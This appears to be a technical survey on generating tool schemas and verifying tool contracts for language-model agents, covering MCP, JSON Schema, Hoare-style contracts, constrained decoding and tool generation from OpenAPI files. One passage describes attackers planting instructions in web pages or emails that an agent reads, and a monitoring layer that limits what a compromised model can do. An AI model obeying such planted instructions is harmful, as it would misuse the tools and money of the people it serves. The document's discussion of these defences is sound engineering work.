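# Generating tool schemas and verifying tool contracts for language-model agents

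## How agents call tools, and what schemas and contracts say

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. Many of these actions are calls to tools, which are programs or services that can, for example, search the web, make a payment or edit a file. The model requests a call by writing text that names the tool and gives its arguments. Only the surrounding program can run the tool, and it may decline to.

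The model needs a description of every tool, and developers usually write these descriptions by hand. Some researchers try to generate them automatically from documentation, code or the published interface of a web service. Others try to add a formal contract for each tool, which states precisely when a call may run and what it changes. Software can then check each call against the contract, or someone can use the contract to prove in advance that the calls will be acceptable.

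### One tool call, step by step

Suppose a shop's customer-service agent can issue refunds with a tool named `refund_order`. The shop offers the tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024 and that many programs now use to offer tools to agents. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a page of the current specification, describes the messages that the protocol uses for tools.

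1. The host program, which runs the agent, contains an MCP client. The client sends a `tools/list` request to the shop's server, and the server answers with a definition of each tool.
2. The host puts these definitions into the model's input, next to the conversation with the customer.
3. The model generates a call, consisting of a tool's name and a set of named arguments: `refund_order`, with `order_id` "A17" and `amount` 25.
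4. The client sends the name and arguments to the server in a `tools/call` request. It may first ask a person to approve, and the specification recommends that a person should always be able to refuse.
5. The server runs the tool and returns a result, as text or as structured data, with a flag for errors.
6. The host adds the result to the model's input. The model then generates another call or a reply to the customer.

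The definition in the first step might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "refund_order",
  "description": "Refund all or part of an order.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": { "type": "string" },
      "amount": { "type": "number", "exclusiveMinimum": 0 }
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount"]
  }
}
```

The sentence under `description` is the tool description, natural-language text that describes to the model what the tool does and when to use it. The name, the arguments and their types make up the tool schema, which a program can check without a language model. A call that omits `amount` breaks the schema, which is usually called interface misuse. Semantic misuse is a call that fits the schema but is wrong for the task, such as refunding the wrong order.

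Servers can refuse calls too. The Model Context Protocol specification requires them to validate all inputs and separates protocol errors (an unknown tool, a malformed request) from tool execution errors (a date in the past, a broken business rule). A server reports an execution error as an ordinary result with a written explanation, so that the model can correct the arguments and try again. A careful programmer at the shop would already have put some limit on refunds into the server's code, but neither the host nor the model can see that limit before the call.

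### MCP, JSON Schema and OpenAPI

MCP specifies the messages between client and server. Its current version is dated 28 July 2026, and *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) gives 30 March 2027 as the target for the next. When the July version came out, the project counted close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). That version made the protocol stateless, meaning that each request is independent of the others. A server that has to connect one call with the next, for example to maintain a shopping basket, returns an identifier, which the model passes back as an argument. The shop therefore keeps the history of an order in its own records, not in the protocol.

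An MCP tool definition can include a name, a display title, a description, icons, an input schema, an output schema for the result, and annotations. It has no field for a precondition or a postcondition. The closest equivalents are the annotations, which consist of a title and four yes-or-no hints: whether the tool only reads, whether its changes can destroy something, whether repeating a call with the same arguments is safe, and whether the tool interacts with the outside world. By default, a client should assume that a tool without annotations can make changes, destroy things and interact with the outside world, and that repeating its calls is unsafe.

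These hints are not binding, so a server can label a tool read-only and still use it to delete files. Clients must therefore distrust annotations unless they trust the server. In a March post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, the project's contributors proposed asking whether each new annotation is a hint or a contract. They argued that an annotation that is useful only when true belongs in the authorization layer, the transport or the runtime, where software can enforce it.

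The `inputSchema` field is written in JSON Schema. JSON is a text format for numbers, strings, lists and named values, and a JSON schema describes which pieces of JSON are acceptable. *JSON Schema Validation* (Wright, Andrews and Hutton, 2020) defines a piece of JSON as valid against a schema if every location in it satisfies all the constraints the schema places on that location. The refund schema needs only a few keywords. `type` restricts the kind of value, `required` lists the names that must be present, and `exclusiveMinimum` sets a number that the value must exceed.

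OpenAPI is a standard format for describing the operations of a web service. It is older than MCP and is not specific to language models. According to the OpenAPI Initiative's *What is OpenAPI?*, its purpose is to let people and computers use a service without its source code or further documentation. An OpenAPI file lists the service's addresses, the parameters of each operation and the ways to log in. It describes data formats in JSON Schema, as IBM's *What is OpenAPI?* notes, so it is an obvious source for generating tool schemas.

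In this literature, "contract" can loosely mean an agreed form for messages and procedures. IBM applies the word to an OpenAPI file, and *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai et al., 2026) describes protocols such as MCP as machine-readable contracts. The stricter sense comes from program verification and is several decades older.

### Preconditions, postconditions and effects

Tony Hoare laid the foundation for contracts in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969). A Hoare triple is now usually written {P} t {Q}, where P is the precondition, t is a program and Q is the postcondition. It means that if P is true when t starts, and t finishes, then Q is true when it finishes. It guarantees nothing about runs that start with P false or never end.

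Hoare also gave rules for deriving triples from the text of a program. The rule for assignment works backwards from the desired result. Suppose that the refund code contains the step `refunded := refunded + amount`, and that the shop wants refunded ≤ paid to be true afterwards. Take that condition and put the new value, refunded + amount, in place of refunded:

refunded + amount ≤ paid, which is the same as amount ≤ paid − refunded.

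This is the weakest precondition that works for the step, because any larger amount would leave the total above what the customer paid.

Bertrand Meyer built preconditions and postconditions into the programming language Eiffel and explained the method in *Applying "Design by Contract"* (1992). The caller must make the precondition true, and in return the routine it calls must make the postcondition true. If the precondition fails, the bug is in the caller, and if the postcondition fails after a proper call, the bug is in the routine. Agents and their tools can be checked separately in the same way. Conformance means that a tool's code agrees with its description or contract. Compliance means that the agent's calls agree with the contract, or with a wider policy about which calls the agent may make. For example, a refund tool's code can be correct while the agent keeps requesting refunds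 that are too large.

Meyer advised against having a routine test its own precondition, because duplicated checks make software more complicated. This advice is reasonable if someone can read the caller's code and correct it. When the caller is a language model, nobody can read its weights and determine which refunds it will request, so the check has to happen outside the model.

Classical planning, a branch of AI, uses a similar structure. Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson designed the planner in *STRIPS* (1971) for problems such as a robot pushing boxes between rooms. They represented the world as a set of logical statements and gave each action a precondition, a list of statements to delete and a list of statements to add. The planner searches for a sequence of actions in which each action's precondition is true just before the action is applied and the goal is true at the end. A refund of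 25 on the order above would delete the statement that the shop has refunded 50 and add the statement that it has refunded 75.

The delete and add lists are the action's effects, the changes it makes to the world or to recorded state. STRIPS assumes that everything outside the two lists stays the same. A Hoare triple doesn't assume this, so a tool could satisfy a postcondition about the refunded total and also erase the customer's address. A useful tool contract therefore has to specify what the call does not change.

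### The refund tool's schema and contract

The schema and contract for `refund_order` are below. The contract refers to the shop's records for the order, and refunded′ is the refunded total after the call.

| | Tool schema | Tool contract |
|---|---|---|
| `order_id` | `"type": "string"`, required | an order with this number exists |
| `amount` | `"type": "number"`, `"exclusiveMinimum": 0`, required | 0 < amount ≤ paid − refunded |
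| After the call | no condition | refunded′ = refunded + amount; the amount paid and all other orders stay the same |
| Needed for checking | the arguments | the arguments, and the records before and after |

Suppose the customer paid 80 for the order and has already been refunded 50. The customer asks for another 45, and the model generates the call. The call fits the schema because 45 is a number above zero, but it breaks the precondition because only 80 − 50 = 30 is left to refund. If the server ran it anyway, the shop would have refunded 95 on an order of 80.

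JSON Schema has a `maximum` keyword, but its value must be a number written into the schema. A maximum of 30 would be correct only for this order, and only until its next refund.

The contract can also allow wrong calls. For example, a refund of 25 on another customer's order may satisfy every condition in the right-hand column. To exclude it, someone would have to add a condition linking the order to the person in the conversation, and the host would have to keep a reliable record of who that person is. Someone also has to write the contract, unless a program can infer it from the tool's behaviour.

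### Testing, checking while running, and proving in advance

A developer can use the refund contract in several ways, and the resulting assurances differ a good deal.

Testing means running the code on chosen cases. The developer sets up the order with 80 paid and 50 refunded, requests a refund of 30, and checks that the total refunded is 80. The developer then requests 45 on a fresh copy of the order and checks that the code refuses. Tests take little effort and catch real bugs, but they are evidence only about the cases tried. An untested combination, such as a refund in another currency, may still fail.

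Checking at run time covers every call that occurs. A monitor, a program between the agent and its tools, looks up the order, calculates paid − refunded, and allows or refuses the call. It doesn't have to predict what the model will request. The records it reads must be correct, though, and must not change between the check and the refund. With 30 left to refund, two simultaneous requests for 20 can both pass if the monitor reads the records for both before either refund goes through. A monitor can also check the postcondition, but only after the money has moved.

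A proof made in advance covers every case, including ones nobody thought of. The statement to be proved is called the proof obligation. For the tool's code, the obligation is the triple itself, for every order and every amount. For a particular call, it is that the precondition is true when the call is made. If the agent requests 25, the obligation is 25 ≤ 80 − 50, which is easy to prove. If it requests 45, the obligation is 45 ≤ 80 − 50, which is false and so can't be proved. Verifying the code does not show that a particular call meets the precondition. If the agent requests 45 from a verified tool and nothing checks the precondition, the triple guarantees nothing about the result.

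### Contracts as a research aim

Work of this kind on agents is recommended in two surveys from early 2026. In *AI Agent Systems*, a survey from January, Xu (2026) describes an agent loop with an explicit checking stage. The model proposes an action based on an observation and whatever it retrieves from memory, verifiers validate the proposal, and only then does the system execute it and update the memory and the environment. Xu finds that current systems do this checking with schemas, lists of allowed tools, prompt conventions, and critics that review an action afterwards. Xu calls for tool contracts as "first-class objects" that would specify the preconditions of a call, the postconditions to check, and the evidence to keep for auditing and undoing the call. Hoare and Meyer did not require keeping evidence, but it makes sense for tools whose effects, such as payments, someone may later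 have to trace and reverse.

Xu also notes that a plan can violate a policy even when each step is acceptable, a problem that contracts for single tools don't address. Such violations are especially hard to rule out when tools behave unpredictably or have hidden state.

*SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, March 2026), a survey of ways to attack agents, argues that the designer has to assume the model may request anything, because an attacker can plant instructions in a web page or an email that the agent reads. It proposes treating the model as an "untrusted proposer" and putting the guarantees into the layer that executes its requests. That layer should be deterministic and small enough to verify. In the proof, the model's output is an arbitrary choice.

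The refund tool shows why that can work. At the start, refunded is 50 and paid is 80, so refunded ≤ paid. The model can propose any amount. If the amount is above paid − refunded, the execution layer refuses and the records don't change. Otherwise, the new refunded total is at most paid. So refunded ≤ paid is still true after each call, and therefore after any number of calls. This holds regardless of how the model was trained or what an attacker wrote to it, as long as the records are correct, the refund code conforms to its contract, the execution layer handles one refund at a time, and there is no other route to the shop's money.

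Dehghantanha counts the model's weights and system prompt, along with sandboxes and schema validators, among the components whose compromise undermines an agent's security. With a verified execution layer, the refund limit would hold even if the model were compromised, but the model could still cause harms that the contract does not mention, such as refunding 25 to the wrong customer.

Both surveys present this as future work, and neither reports building or measuring such a system. Dehghantanha lists three obstacles: the enormous number of states a long task can pass through, the randomness of the model and its surroundings, and the agent's partial view of the world it acts on. The survey's criteria for success are policies that a machine can check, a trace of the offending steps whenever a check fails, and verified enforcement while the agent runs.

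## What a schema can and cannot guarantee

A tool call is schema-valid if its arguments fit the tool's schema. A program can check this without consulting the shop's records or the conversation, so validity is easy to enforce. But the shop should still refuse some valid calls, such as the request to refund 45 when only 30 was left.

### Checking a finished call

The simplest way to enforce a schema is to let the model write the whole call and then check it. *Try, Check and Retry* (2026) describes a typical rule-based checker, which tests whether the named tool exists, whether the argument names match the definition, whether all required arguments are present, and whether each value has the right type.

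Whether the model can correct a failed call depends partly on the server's error message. *Improving tool-call reliability with JSON Schema 2020-12* (Caldeira, 2026) illustrates this with a fictitious bank's `transfer_funds` tool, which requires an approval code for transfers above 10,000 dollars. One version of the tool includes this rule only in its description, while a stricter version puts it in the schema with the keywords `if` and `then`. An agent requests a transfer of 12,500 dollars without the code. The strict version returns an error naming the missing field, and the agent copies the code from its prompt and succeeds on the next call. The other version returns only "transfer rejected", and the agent stops.

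Caldeira deliberately left the code out of the first call, because a capable model often includes it straight away, and had the agent retry only after schema errors. The demonstration therefore shows how a repair works but not how often agents need one. The bank's ledger rejects the incomplete transfer in both versions. The schema can only check that the right code is present, and Caldeira notes that a real bank would verify the approval itself on the server.

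### Constrained decoding, one token at a time

When a call is checked only after the model has written it, each mistake requires another attempt. Constrained decoding prevents these mistakes while the model is writing. A language model generates text in tokens, short pieces such as a word, a number or a punctuation mark. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it picks one. With constrained decoding, the software first rules out every token that would make a valid call impossible. It compiles the schema into a grammar beforehand to make this fast.

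Suppose the refund agent has so far written `{"order_id": "A17", "amount": ` and the model gives these (invented) probabilities for the next token:

| Next token | Probability | Can a valid call follow? | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| `"` | 0.40 | no, it begins a string | 0 |
| `45` | 0.30 | yes | 0.67 |
| `25` | 0.15 | yes | 0.33 |
| `null` | 0.10 | no, it is not a number | 0 |
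| `-` | 0.05 | no, it begins a negative number | 0 |

The software sets the forbidden tokens to zero and divides the others by their sum, 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.45. In general, if V is the set of permitted tokens and p(t) is the model's probability for token t, the new probability is

p′(t) = p(t) / Σ p(u), summed over all u in V, for t in V, and p′(t) = 0 otherwise.

Without the constraint, the most likely token was a quotation mark, which might have led to `"45"`, a string that the server would have rejected. With the constraint, 45 is still twice as likely as 25. The shop can refund only 30 more on this order, so the most likely call is now a valid request for too much money.

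### Strict tool use and its exceptions

Model providers offer constrained decoding as a setting on each tool. According to Anthropic's *Strict tool use*, a tool with `strict: true` always receives arguments that match its schema. Its example is a booking tool that needs a whole number of passengers. Without the setting, the model might write `"two"` or `"2"` instead of `2`. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide recommends always turning on the equivalent setting.

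Both companies support only part of JSON Schema, and in strict mode neither would accept the refund schema from the previous section unchanged. Both require `additionalProperties: false`, which forbids arguments that the schema doesn't list.

Requiring the amount to be positive is harder. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* lists `exclusiveMinimum` as a supported keyword. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists numerical constraints such as `minimum` and `maximum` as unsupported, and a request that uses an unsupported feature fails with an error. A developer using Anthropic's models would therefore have to drop the condition from the strict schema. In the step above, the minus sign would then have a probability of 0.05 / 0.50 = 0.10. The developer could instead take the amount as a string of cents and require the pattern `^[1-9][0-9]*$`, since Anthropic supports simple patterns.

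Despite the guarantee, the output may not match the schema if the model refuses for safety reasons or reaches its length limit. Anthropic and OpenAI both tell developers to handle these cases. Anthropic also warns that a value chosen from a fixed list may come back with different capitalization. OpenAI turns strict mode off when a fine-tuned model (one that a customer has trained further) makes several calls in one turn.

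Large grammars take a long time to compile, so Anthropic allows at most 20 strict tools in a request. An agent with 50 tools has to leave at least 30 of them unconstrained. Because of these exceptions, a server that moves money should still validate its inputs, as the MCP specification requires, even though Anthropic advertises strict tool use as removing the need to validate and retry calls.

### Which refund conditions fit into a schema

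| Condition | Can JSON Schema express it? |
|---|---|
| `amount` is a number | yes, with `type` |
| `amount` is above zero | yes, with `exclusiveMinimum` |
| `order_id` is a letter followed by digits | yes, with `pattern` |
| a refund above 500 comes with an approval code | yes, with `if` and `then` |
| the order exists | only by listing every order |
| `amount` ≤ paid − refunded | no |
| the order belongs to this customer | no |

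No schema keyword, including a fixed `maximum`, can express the refund limit. The shop should accept a request for 25 when 30 is left to refund and refuse it when only 20 is left, but the arguments and the schema are the same both times, so the validator returns the same result. The same is true of any condition that depends on the shop's changing records.

Adding the remaining amount as a third argument wouldn't help, because the model would be supplying the limit on its own refund. Standard JSON Schema also has no keyword for comparing two arguments.

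A developer can prevent some wrong calls by removing arguments from a tool's schema. OpenAI advises against having the model fill in values the program already has, and gives a refund as its example. If the customer has already picked the order from a menu, the program can supply the `order_id` itself. The refund tool then doesn't need that argument, so the model can't give the wrong ID.

### Valid calls that are wrong

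*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measures how much constrained decoding improves tool calls on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark that compares each call with an expected function and arguments. The Llama and Mistral models tested already wrote well-formed calls every time, and constrained decoding changed their accuracy by 0.0 percentage points. For Qwen3-8B, constrained decoding raised the share of well-formed calls by 15.5 points but accuracy by only 5.5, which suggests that about two in three of the repaired calls were still wrong.

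Some of the remaining errors are hard to attribute to the format. In one example from *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026), a call to `calculate_tax` matched its schema but omitted the city, which was optional in the schema but could be inferred from the request.

A constraint can also rule out the right answer. If the software forces the model to choose from a list of ten tool names, the model can no longer decline to call a tool. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) gives the example of a weather tool called in answer to a legal question. In *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025), restricting tool names raised Qwen2.5-7B's rate of correct tool choices from 49.5% to 78.1% on RoTBench, a benchmark with corrupted tool definitions. But under the same restriction, Qwen2.5-3B fell from 83.6% to 60.9% on the reliability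 part of another benchmark, MetaTool, probably because the restriction pushed it towards calling a tool when none was suitable, even though the permitted list included an entry for "none".

*The Constraint Tax* (2026), a study of small models, concludes that constraints help when they remove syntax errors without disturbing the model's search for an answer, and hurt when they turn visible format errors into wrong decisions in a valid format. The second case matters more than an accuracy score indicates when an agent can spend money, because a well-formed refund of the wrong amount goes through unless something else stops it, while a server can reject a malformed one without any loss.

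### Prose and schema from the same source

Schemas often contain more information than ordinary documentation, which makes it hard to compare the two fairly. *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) reports a small experiment, published in March, that avoided this problem by generating both a prose description and a JSON schema from one master definition of each tool's inputs. One group of agents received the prose, and another received the schema. A third received the schema and, after each invalid call, a structured error message about the field that was wrong. The agents had to find and fix faults in a simulated software system within 3, 5, 8 or 12 steps.

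Sigdel and Baral counted execution failures as well as interface misuse and semantic misuse. An execution failure was a valid call that could not run because a precondition was false, for example that a file existed. To detect semantic misuse, they specified acceptable sequences of calls for each task and counted every valid call that fit none of them.

| Average per run | Prose | Schema | Schema and structured errors |
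|---|---|---|---|
| Interface misuse | 5.39 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
| Execution failures | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Semantic misuse | 0.93 | 3.03 | 3.03 |

The schema reduced interface misuse by about a third, while semantic misuse more than tripled. This increase doesn't show that schemas make a model choose worse actions, because a malformed call can't count as semantic misuse, so a model that writes fewer malformed calls has more opportunities for semantic misuse. If the categories don't overlap, failed calls add up to 6.86 per run with prose and 6.75 with a schema. The four step limits average 7, so almost every step failed in every condition.

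The agent in every run was Qwen2.5 0.5B, which has half a billion parameters and is tiny by current standards. It completed none of the eight tasks in any of the 276 scored runs. Sigdel and Baral acknowledge that the experiment therefore can't show whether schemas or better error messages help an agent finish its work. The drop in interface misuse also may not carry over to models that seldom write malformed calls.

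### Equivalent schemas, different success rates

A developer can offer the same actions through many different schemas. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, tested in September how much the choice matters. They built a simulated environment with 168 operations on things like thermostats, calendars and car navigation, and wrote 2,748 tasks, each needing between one and six calls. They then rewrote the original schema with nine kinds of change:

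- **Tool boundaries:** merging several tools into one that takes an `operation` argument, or splitting a tool by the values of an argument.
- **Appearance:** nesting the arguments inside an object, renaming tools, removing descriptions, or reordering arguments.
- **Number of calls:** requiring the agent to open a transaction, write each argument separately and commit; to look up a reference before using it; or to ask for a tool's argument names before calling it.

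Under the transaction scheme, a refund would take four calls: one to open it, one for the order, one for the amount and one to commit, with nothing taking effect until the commit call.

To check that a rewritten schema was equivalent to the original, the researchers started from the correct actions for each task. Software translated these actions into calls under the new schema, ran the calls, and decoded them back into original actions. The schema passed only if the decoded actions matched and the environment ended in the same state. About 50,000 checks exposed three errors in the rewriting code before the evaluation and none afterwards. These checks are tests in the sense of the previous section. They show that the correct solutions still work under each schema, but they don't prove equivalence, because two schemas could still differ on some untested sequence of calls.

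Nine open models (those with downloadable weights) attempted the tasks under all 32 schemas, the original and 31 rewritten ones. Two closed models, gpt-6-luna and GLM-5.3-Flash, attempted them under 13. A run succeeded only if the agent carried out exactly the right actions. Success ranged from 0% to 97%, depending on the schema. Merging all the tools of a domain into one lowered the open models' success rate by a median of 19 points, while splitting tools did little damage. Changing a schema's appearance also had little effect on most models. Adding transactions or a step to ask for argument names reduced most of the older models to a fraction of their normal success, often to near zero. The newest open models did much better under these changes. Success still varied by 32 points for both closed models.

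Calls under equivalent schemas have the same effects, but the model may not be equally likely to write them. That likelihood depends on the schema's text and the model's training. To separate wrong choices from wrong wording, Liu and colleagues reran the tasks and executed calls that broke the schema whenever they could be decoded into an original action. The largest recovery came under the fully merged schema, where several Qwen models had kept calling the original tools by name although those tools were no longer available. These models had often chosen the right action but written it in the wrong form.

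Schemas that need more calls also create more chances to fail. If each call independently had a 95% chance of being right, a model would complete a five-call transaction only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). The number of calls isn't the whole explanation, though, because models that could handle the reference lookup did at least as well with it as without it.

Training helped, within limits. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, on either the original schema alone or a rotation of seven schemas. These are the resulting success rates:

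| Schema | Before training | Trained on the original schema | Trained on seven schemas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Fully merged | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Transaction | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| Asking for argument names | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.75 |

More training on the original schema did not make the hard schemas easier. Training fixed failures only on the schemas it included and on new combinations or close variants of the same changes. Schemas with a new kind of change remained as difficult as before. Constrained decoding was not a substitute for this training, because forcing the first call to fit the schema raised success by 0.29 under the fully merged schema but lowered it by 0.11 under the transaction schema.

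Most of these results come from short, artificial requests. The researchers also rewrote the tools of four public benchmarks, and on three of them Qwen3.5-27B still lost between 0.26 and 0.67 under the schemas that merged tools. Those runs discarded invalid calls without returning an error message, so the losses might be smaller on a server that lets the model try again.

Anyone choosing between equivalent schemas, including automatically generated ones, has to test them on the intended model and tasks. Liu and colleagues ranked the schemas for a model fairly well by running about 100 of the tasks on each. The rank correlation with the full results was 0.81, where 1 means an identical order. Tests built from the schema alone gave correlations of at most 0.57.

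## Generating schemas from API specifications, documentation and code

Liu and colleagues could compare schemas because they already had one for each of their 168 operations. A company that wants agents to use its service usually starts instead with an API, the interface through which other programs use the service. Most are REST APIs, in which a program sends an HTTP request, such as GET to read something or POST to create something, to an address that identifies an order, a customer or a file. Large APIs have hundreds of operations, so several projects try to generate the tools from material the company already has.

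### What each source supplies

| Source | Supplies | Usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAPI file | addresses, operation names, argument types, login method | advice on when to use an operation, and conditions on the service's records |
| Prose documentation | purposes, examples, some business rules | a fixed structure, complete types, sample values |
| Source code | argument types and the checks the program makes | explanations for an outsider, and rules that other programs enforce |

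Code contains the most information, but common generators use little of it. In Python, a developer can write a marker such as `@mcp.tool()` above a function, and the MCP software builds a tool from it:

```python
@mcp.tool()
def refund_order(order_id: str, amount: float):
    """Refund all or part of an order."""
    order = orders[order_id]
    if amount > order.paid - order.refunded:
        raise ValueError("more than is left to refund")
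    ...
```

The software copies the function's name, the two arguments with their types, and the sentence in quotation marks. It ignores the `if` line, so the schema lacks the refund limit even though the code enforces it. Inferring a precondition from a function's body is harder. The quality of the copied sentence depends on the developer who wrote it, and *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) notes that quality varies widely among the more than ten thousand public MCP servers.

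### What official MCP servers offer

Mastouri, Ksontini and colleagues (2025), in *From REST to MCP*, studied how developers build MCP servers before trying to automate the work. They began with the 345 servers in Anthropic's official catalogue in July 2025 and kept 116. The others had no usable code, came from vendors without a public REST API, or had fewer than ten stars on GitHub. Two of the 116 build a different set of tools for each user, which left 114 to classify. Of these, 87 have only tools that call the vendor's REST API and another 14 have some that do, for a combined 88.6%. The share among all official servers is probably lower, because the selection excluded vendors without a public REST API.

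In 80 of these 87 servers, every tool just passes its arguments to the API and returns the answer, so a program could write that code. But developers also choose which operations to offer. For 42 servers, the vendor published an OpenAPI file, and the median server offered 19% of the operations in it. The median was 68% for APIs with at most 25 operations and 6% for those with more than 300. These figures are estimates because GPT-4.1 matched most of the tools to operations, and on a hand-labelled sample it found exactly the right match for 78% of tools.

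Developers favour operations that read or list data. They leave out most operations that delete things or manage users, permissions and settings. About 90% of the tools they write correspond to exactly one operation.

### From an OpenAPI entry to a refund tool

AutoMCP, the generator that Mastouri and colleagues built, in its basic form turns every operation into one tool. Suppose the shop has this (invented) OpenAPI file:

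```yaml
servers:
  - url: /v1
paths:
  /orders/{order_id}/refunds:
    post:
      operationId: refund_order
      summary: Refund all or part of an order.
      parameters:
        - name: order_id
          in: path
          required: true
          schema: { type: string }
      requestBody:
        content:
          application/json:
            schema:
              type: object
              properties:
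                amount: { type: number }
```

1. AutoMCP reads the file, detects which version of OpenAPI it uses, and takes the service's address from `servers`.
2. It replaces each reference to a definition elsewhere in the file with the definition itself, and fixes small faults such as duplicate operation names.
3. It looks for login methods and creates a settings file where the developer can enter passwords and keys.
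4. For each operation, it gathers the arguments from the address and the request body into one schema, and writes a Python function that sends the request.
5. It saves these functions as an MCP server.

The result is a tool named `refund_order` with a string `order_id` and a number `amount`, much like the hand-written one. But the file answers only the first of these questions, so for the rest the generator has to guess or use a default:

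| Question | In the file | In the generated tool |
|---|---|---|
| What types are the arguments? | string and number | the same types |
| Must a call include `amount`? | nothing, which in OpenAPI means no | the model may omit it |
| Is `amount` in dollars or cents? | nothing | the model has to guess |
| Which host runs the service? | only `/v1` | the request has nowhere to go |
| How does a program log in? | nothing | the request carries no credentials |
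| How much may the shop refund? | nothing | any number fits |

Every call fails without the host and login, so the developer will notice at once that they are missing. The other gaps are easier to miss because calls can still succeed. For example, if the service counts in cents, an agent that enters 25 to refund $25 will refund only 25 cents.

### Why a quarter of the generated tools failed

To measure how often direct translation works, Mastouri and colleagues collected 80 specifications: those of the 42 servers and a sample of public ones. The results cover only 77, and the paper does not explain why. The success rates and tool counts below are for these 77 APIs, which have 8,890 operations in total. The researchers tried 2,190 of the generated tools, aiming to cover every operation in small APIs and a varied sample in larger ones.

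A tool counted as working if it loaded without errors, the service returned a successful response, and a tester could observe the intended effect, for example by looking up the record the tool was supposed to change. Claude made the calls, but each prompt named the tool and supplied valid arguments, so the test doesn't show whether a model would choose the right tool or fill in the arguments correctly.

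By this standard, 1,666 tools (76%) worked. For 59 of the 77 APIs, every sampled tool worked. For 15 of the other 18, all or most of the sampled tools failed, because a single defect in a specification can disable a whole server.

| Defect in the specification | APIs | Sampled tools | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing login method | 8 | 416 | Apaleo's file lacks the address that issues access tokens |
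| Incomplete service address | 7 | 149 | ADP's file has an unfilled placeholder |
| Missing header or token prefix | 5 | 121 | Notion requires a version header |
| Operation wrongly marked as public | 2 | 24 | Notion requires a login to read a page |
| Wrong argument type | 1 | 4 | GitLab's file requires a whole number where the service takes text |

The counts overlap because some APIs had several defects. In nearly all the failures, the testers could not reach the service or log in. Only four failures involved wrong argument types, but the testers supplied valid arguments, so poor descriptions had little chance to cause an error.

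### Repairing the specification

Mastouri and colleagues also wrote a repair program, SpecFix, which compares the OpenAPI file with the vendor's documentation. It loads the documentation in a browser, extracts the text and applies six fixed rules. One rule reports a defect if the documentation mentions a login but the file doesn't declare one. GPT-4.1 then decides whether each reported defect is real and writes the smallest correction. For the refund shop, SpecFix would check for the host and the login method but not for the unit of `amount`.

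SpecFix covers the first three kinds of defect in the table, which affected 16 APIs. It found 19 of the 20 defects and repaired 16 of them correctly. In two of the failed repairs, the documentation gave no usable address, and the model filled in the placeholder `https://api.example.com`. The repairs raised the number of working tools to 2,063 of 2,190, or 94.2%.

More than half of this gain came from two APIs, Stripe and GitHub, where correcting the login fixed 151 and 81 tools. The number of APIs that fully succeeded rose from 59 to 67 out of 77. The repairs also broke ten working tools by adding login requirements that the operations did not have. Because the researchers derived the defect categories from failures in these same APIs, SpecFix may do worse on new ones.

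The published row for Twelve Data, a financial data service, does not fit the totals. It lists 5 successes in 161 calls, but the total of 1,666 successes requires 156 from this service. The row is probably a misprint, since the analysis of failures leaves out Twelve Data. If the row were right, the initial success rate would be 69%.

### Starting from prose

Many services have no OpenAPI file. In *ToolFactory*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Llama 3 8B to extract the same information from ordinary documentation pages. The model fills in a form with each operation's address, method and arguments, and a script turns the form into a Python tool. The researchers collected 167 sets of documentation covering 744 operations, all from services that need no login, and so avoided the most common cause of failure in AutoMCP's tests.

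They tested on 34 held-out documents with 117 operations. They first generated tools from reference forms that GPT-4o had filled in and people had checked. A tool passed if the service reported success and returned something other than an error or an empty answer. Even with the checked forms, only 50 of the 117 tools passed. The trained model, working from the documentation, produced 66 tools, of which 26 passed.

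Wrong argument values were the main cause of failure. For example, a database may require an identifier in its own format even though the argument is documented only as "ID". Ni and colleagues collected values from tools that already worked and tried them on tools with similar arguments. They tested this method on 92 working tools for research on glycans (sugar molecules), after removing the sample values. It found working values for 33 of the tools, while GPT-4o found them for 17 with up to ten guesses per tool. Trying values until one works is harmless when a tool only looks something up, but with a refund tool, each successful guess would issue a real refund.

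### Adding descriptions and examples

A specification can have enough detail for software to call an API but too little for a model to use it well. ACE, a system from IBM Research, prompts a language model to write missing descriptions and sample values, using clues in the OpenAPI file such as operation names, paths and permitted values. For the refund tool's `amount` argument, the clues would be its name, its type and the word "refund", so the model might well write "amount in dollars" with no evidence that the service uses dollars.

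Agarwal, Gupta and colleagues, in *Automated Creation and Enrichment Framework for Improved Invocation of Enterprise APIs*, tested ACE on 86 operations of Kubernetes, a system for running software on many servers, with 164 requests. These are the percentages of requests for which the agent chose the right tool:

| Model | Original text | New tool descriptions | New descriptions of tools and arguments, with examples |
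|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-8B | 71.8 | 59.2 | 65.3 |
| Llama-70B | 90.3 | 93.2 | 91.2 |
| Llama-405B | 91.3 | 89.5 | 92.0 |

The added text made the smallest model worse at choosing tools, and the researchers suspect that the length confused it. The text helped Llama-70B more with arguments than with choosing tools, and its share of incorrect arguments fell from 19.1% to 12.0%.

In an internal test with 46 IT support tools, ACE's text improved tool selection and calling by 27% compared with using only the tools' names as descriptions, and did about as well as developers' descriptions. A team that already has careful descriptions should expect a much smaller improvement.

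### How many tools to show a model

Translating GitHub's OpenAPI file one-to-one produces 1,114 tools, while GitHub's own MCP server has 51. Several studies suggest that a model would perform worse with the longer list. *LongFuncEval* (2025) tests models by placing the right function among randomly chosen irrelevant ones, and Mastouri and colleagues cite performance losses of 7% to 85% on this test as the list grows. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by 10 to 16 points when a model saw 100 candidates instead of 10, although the right one was almost always among them.

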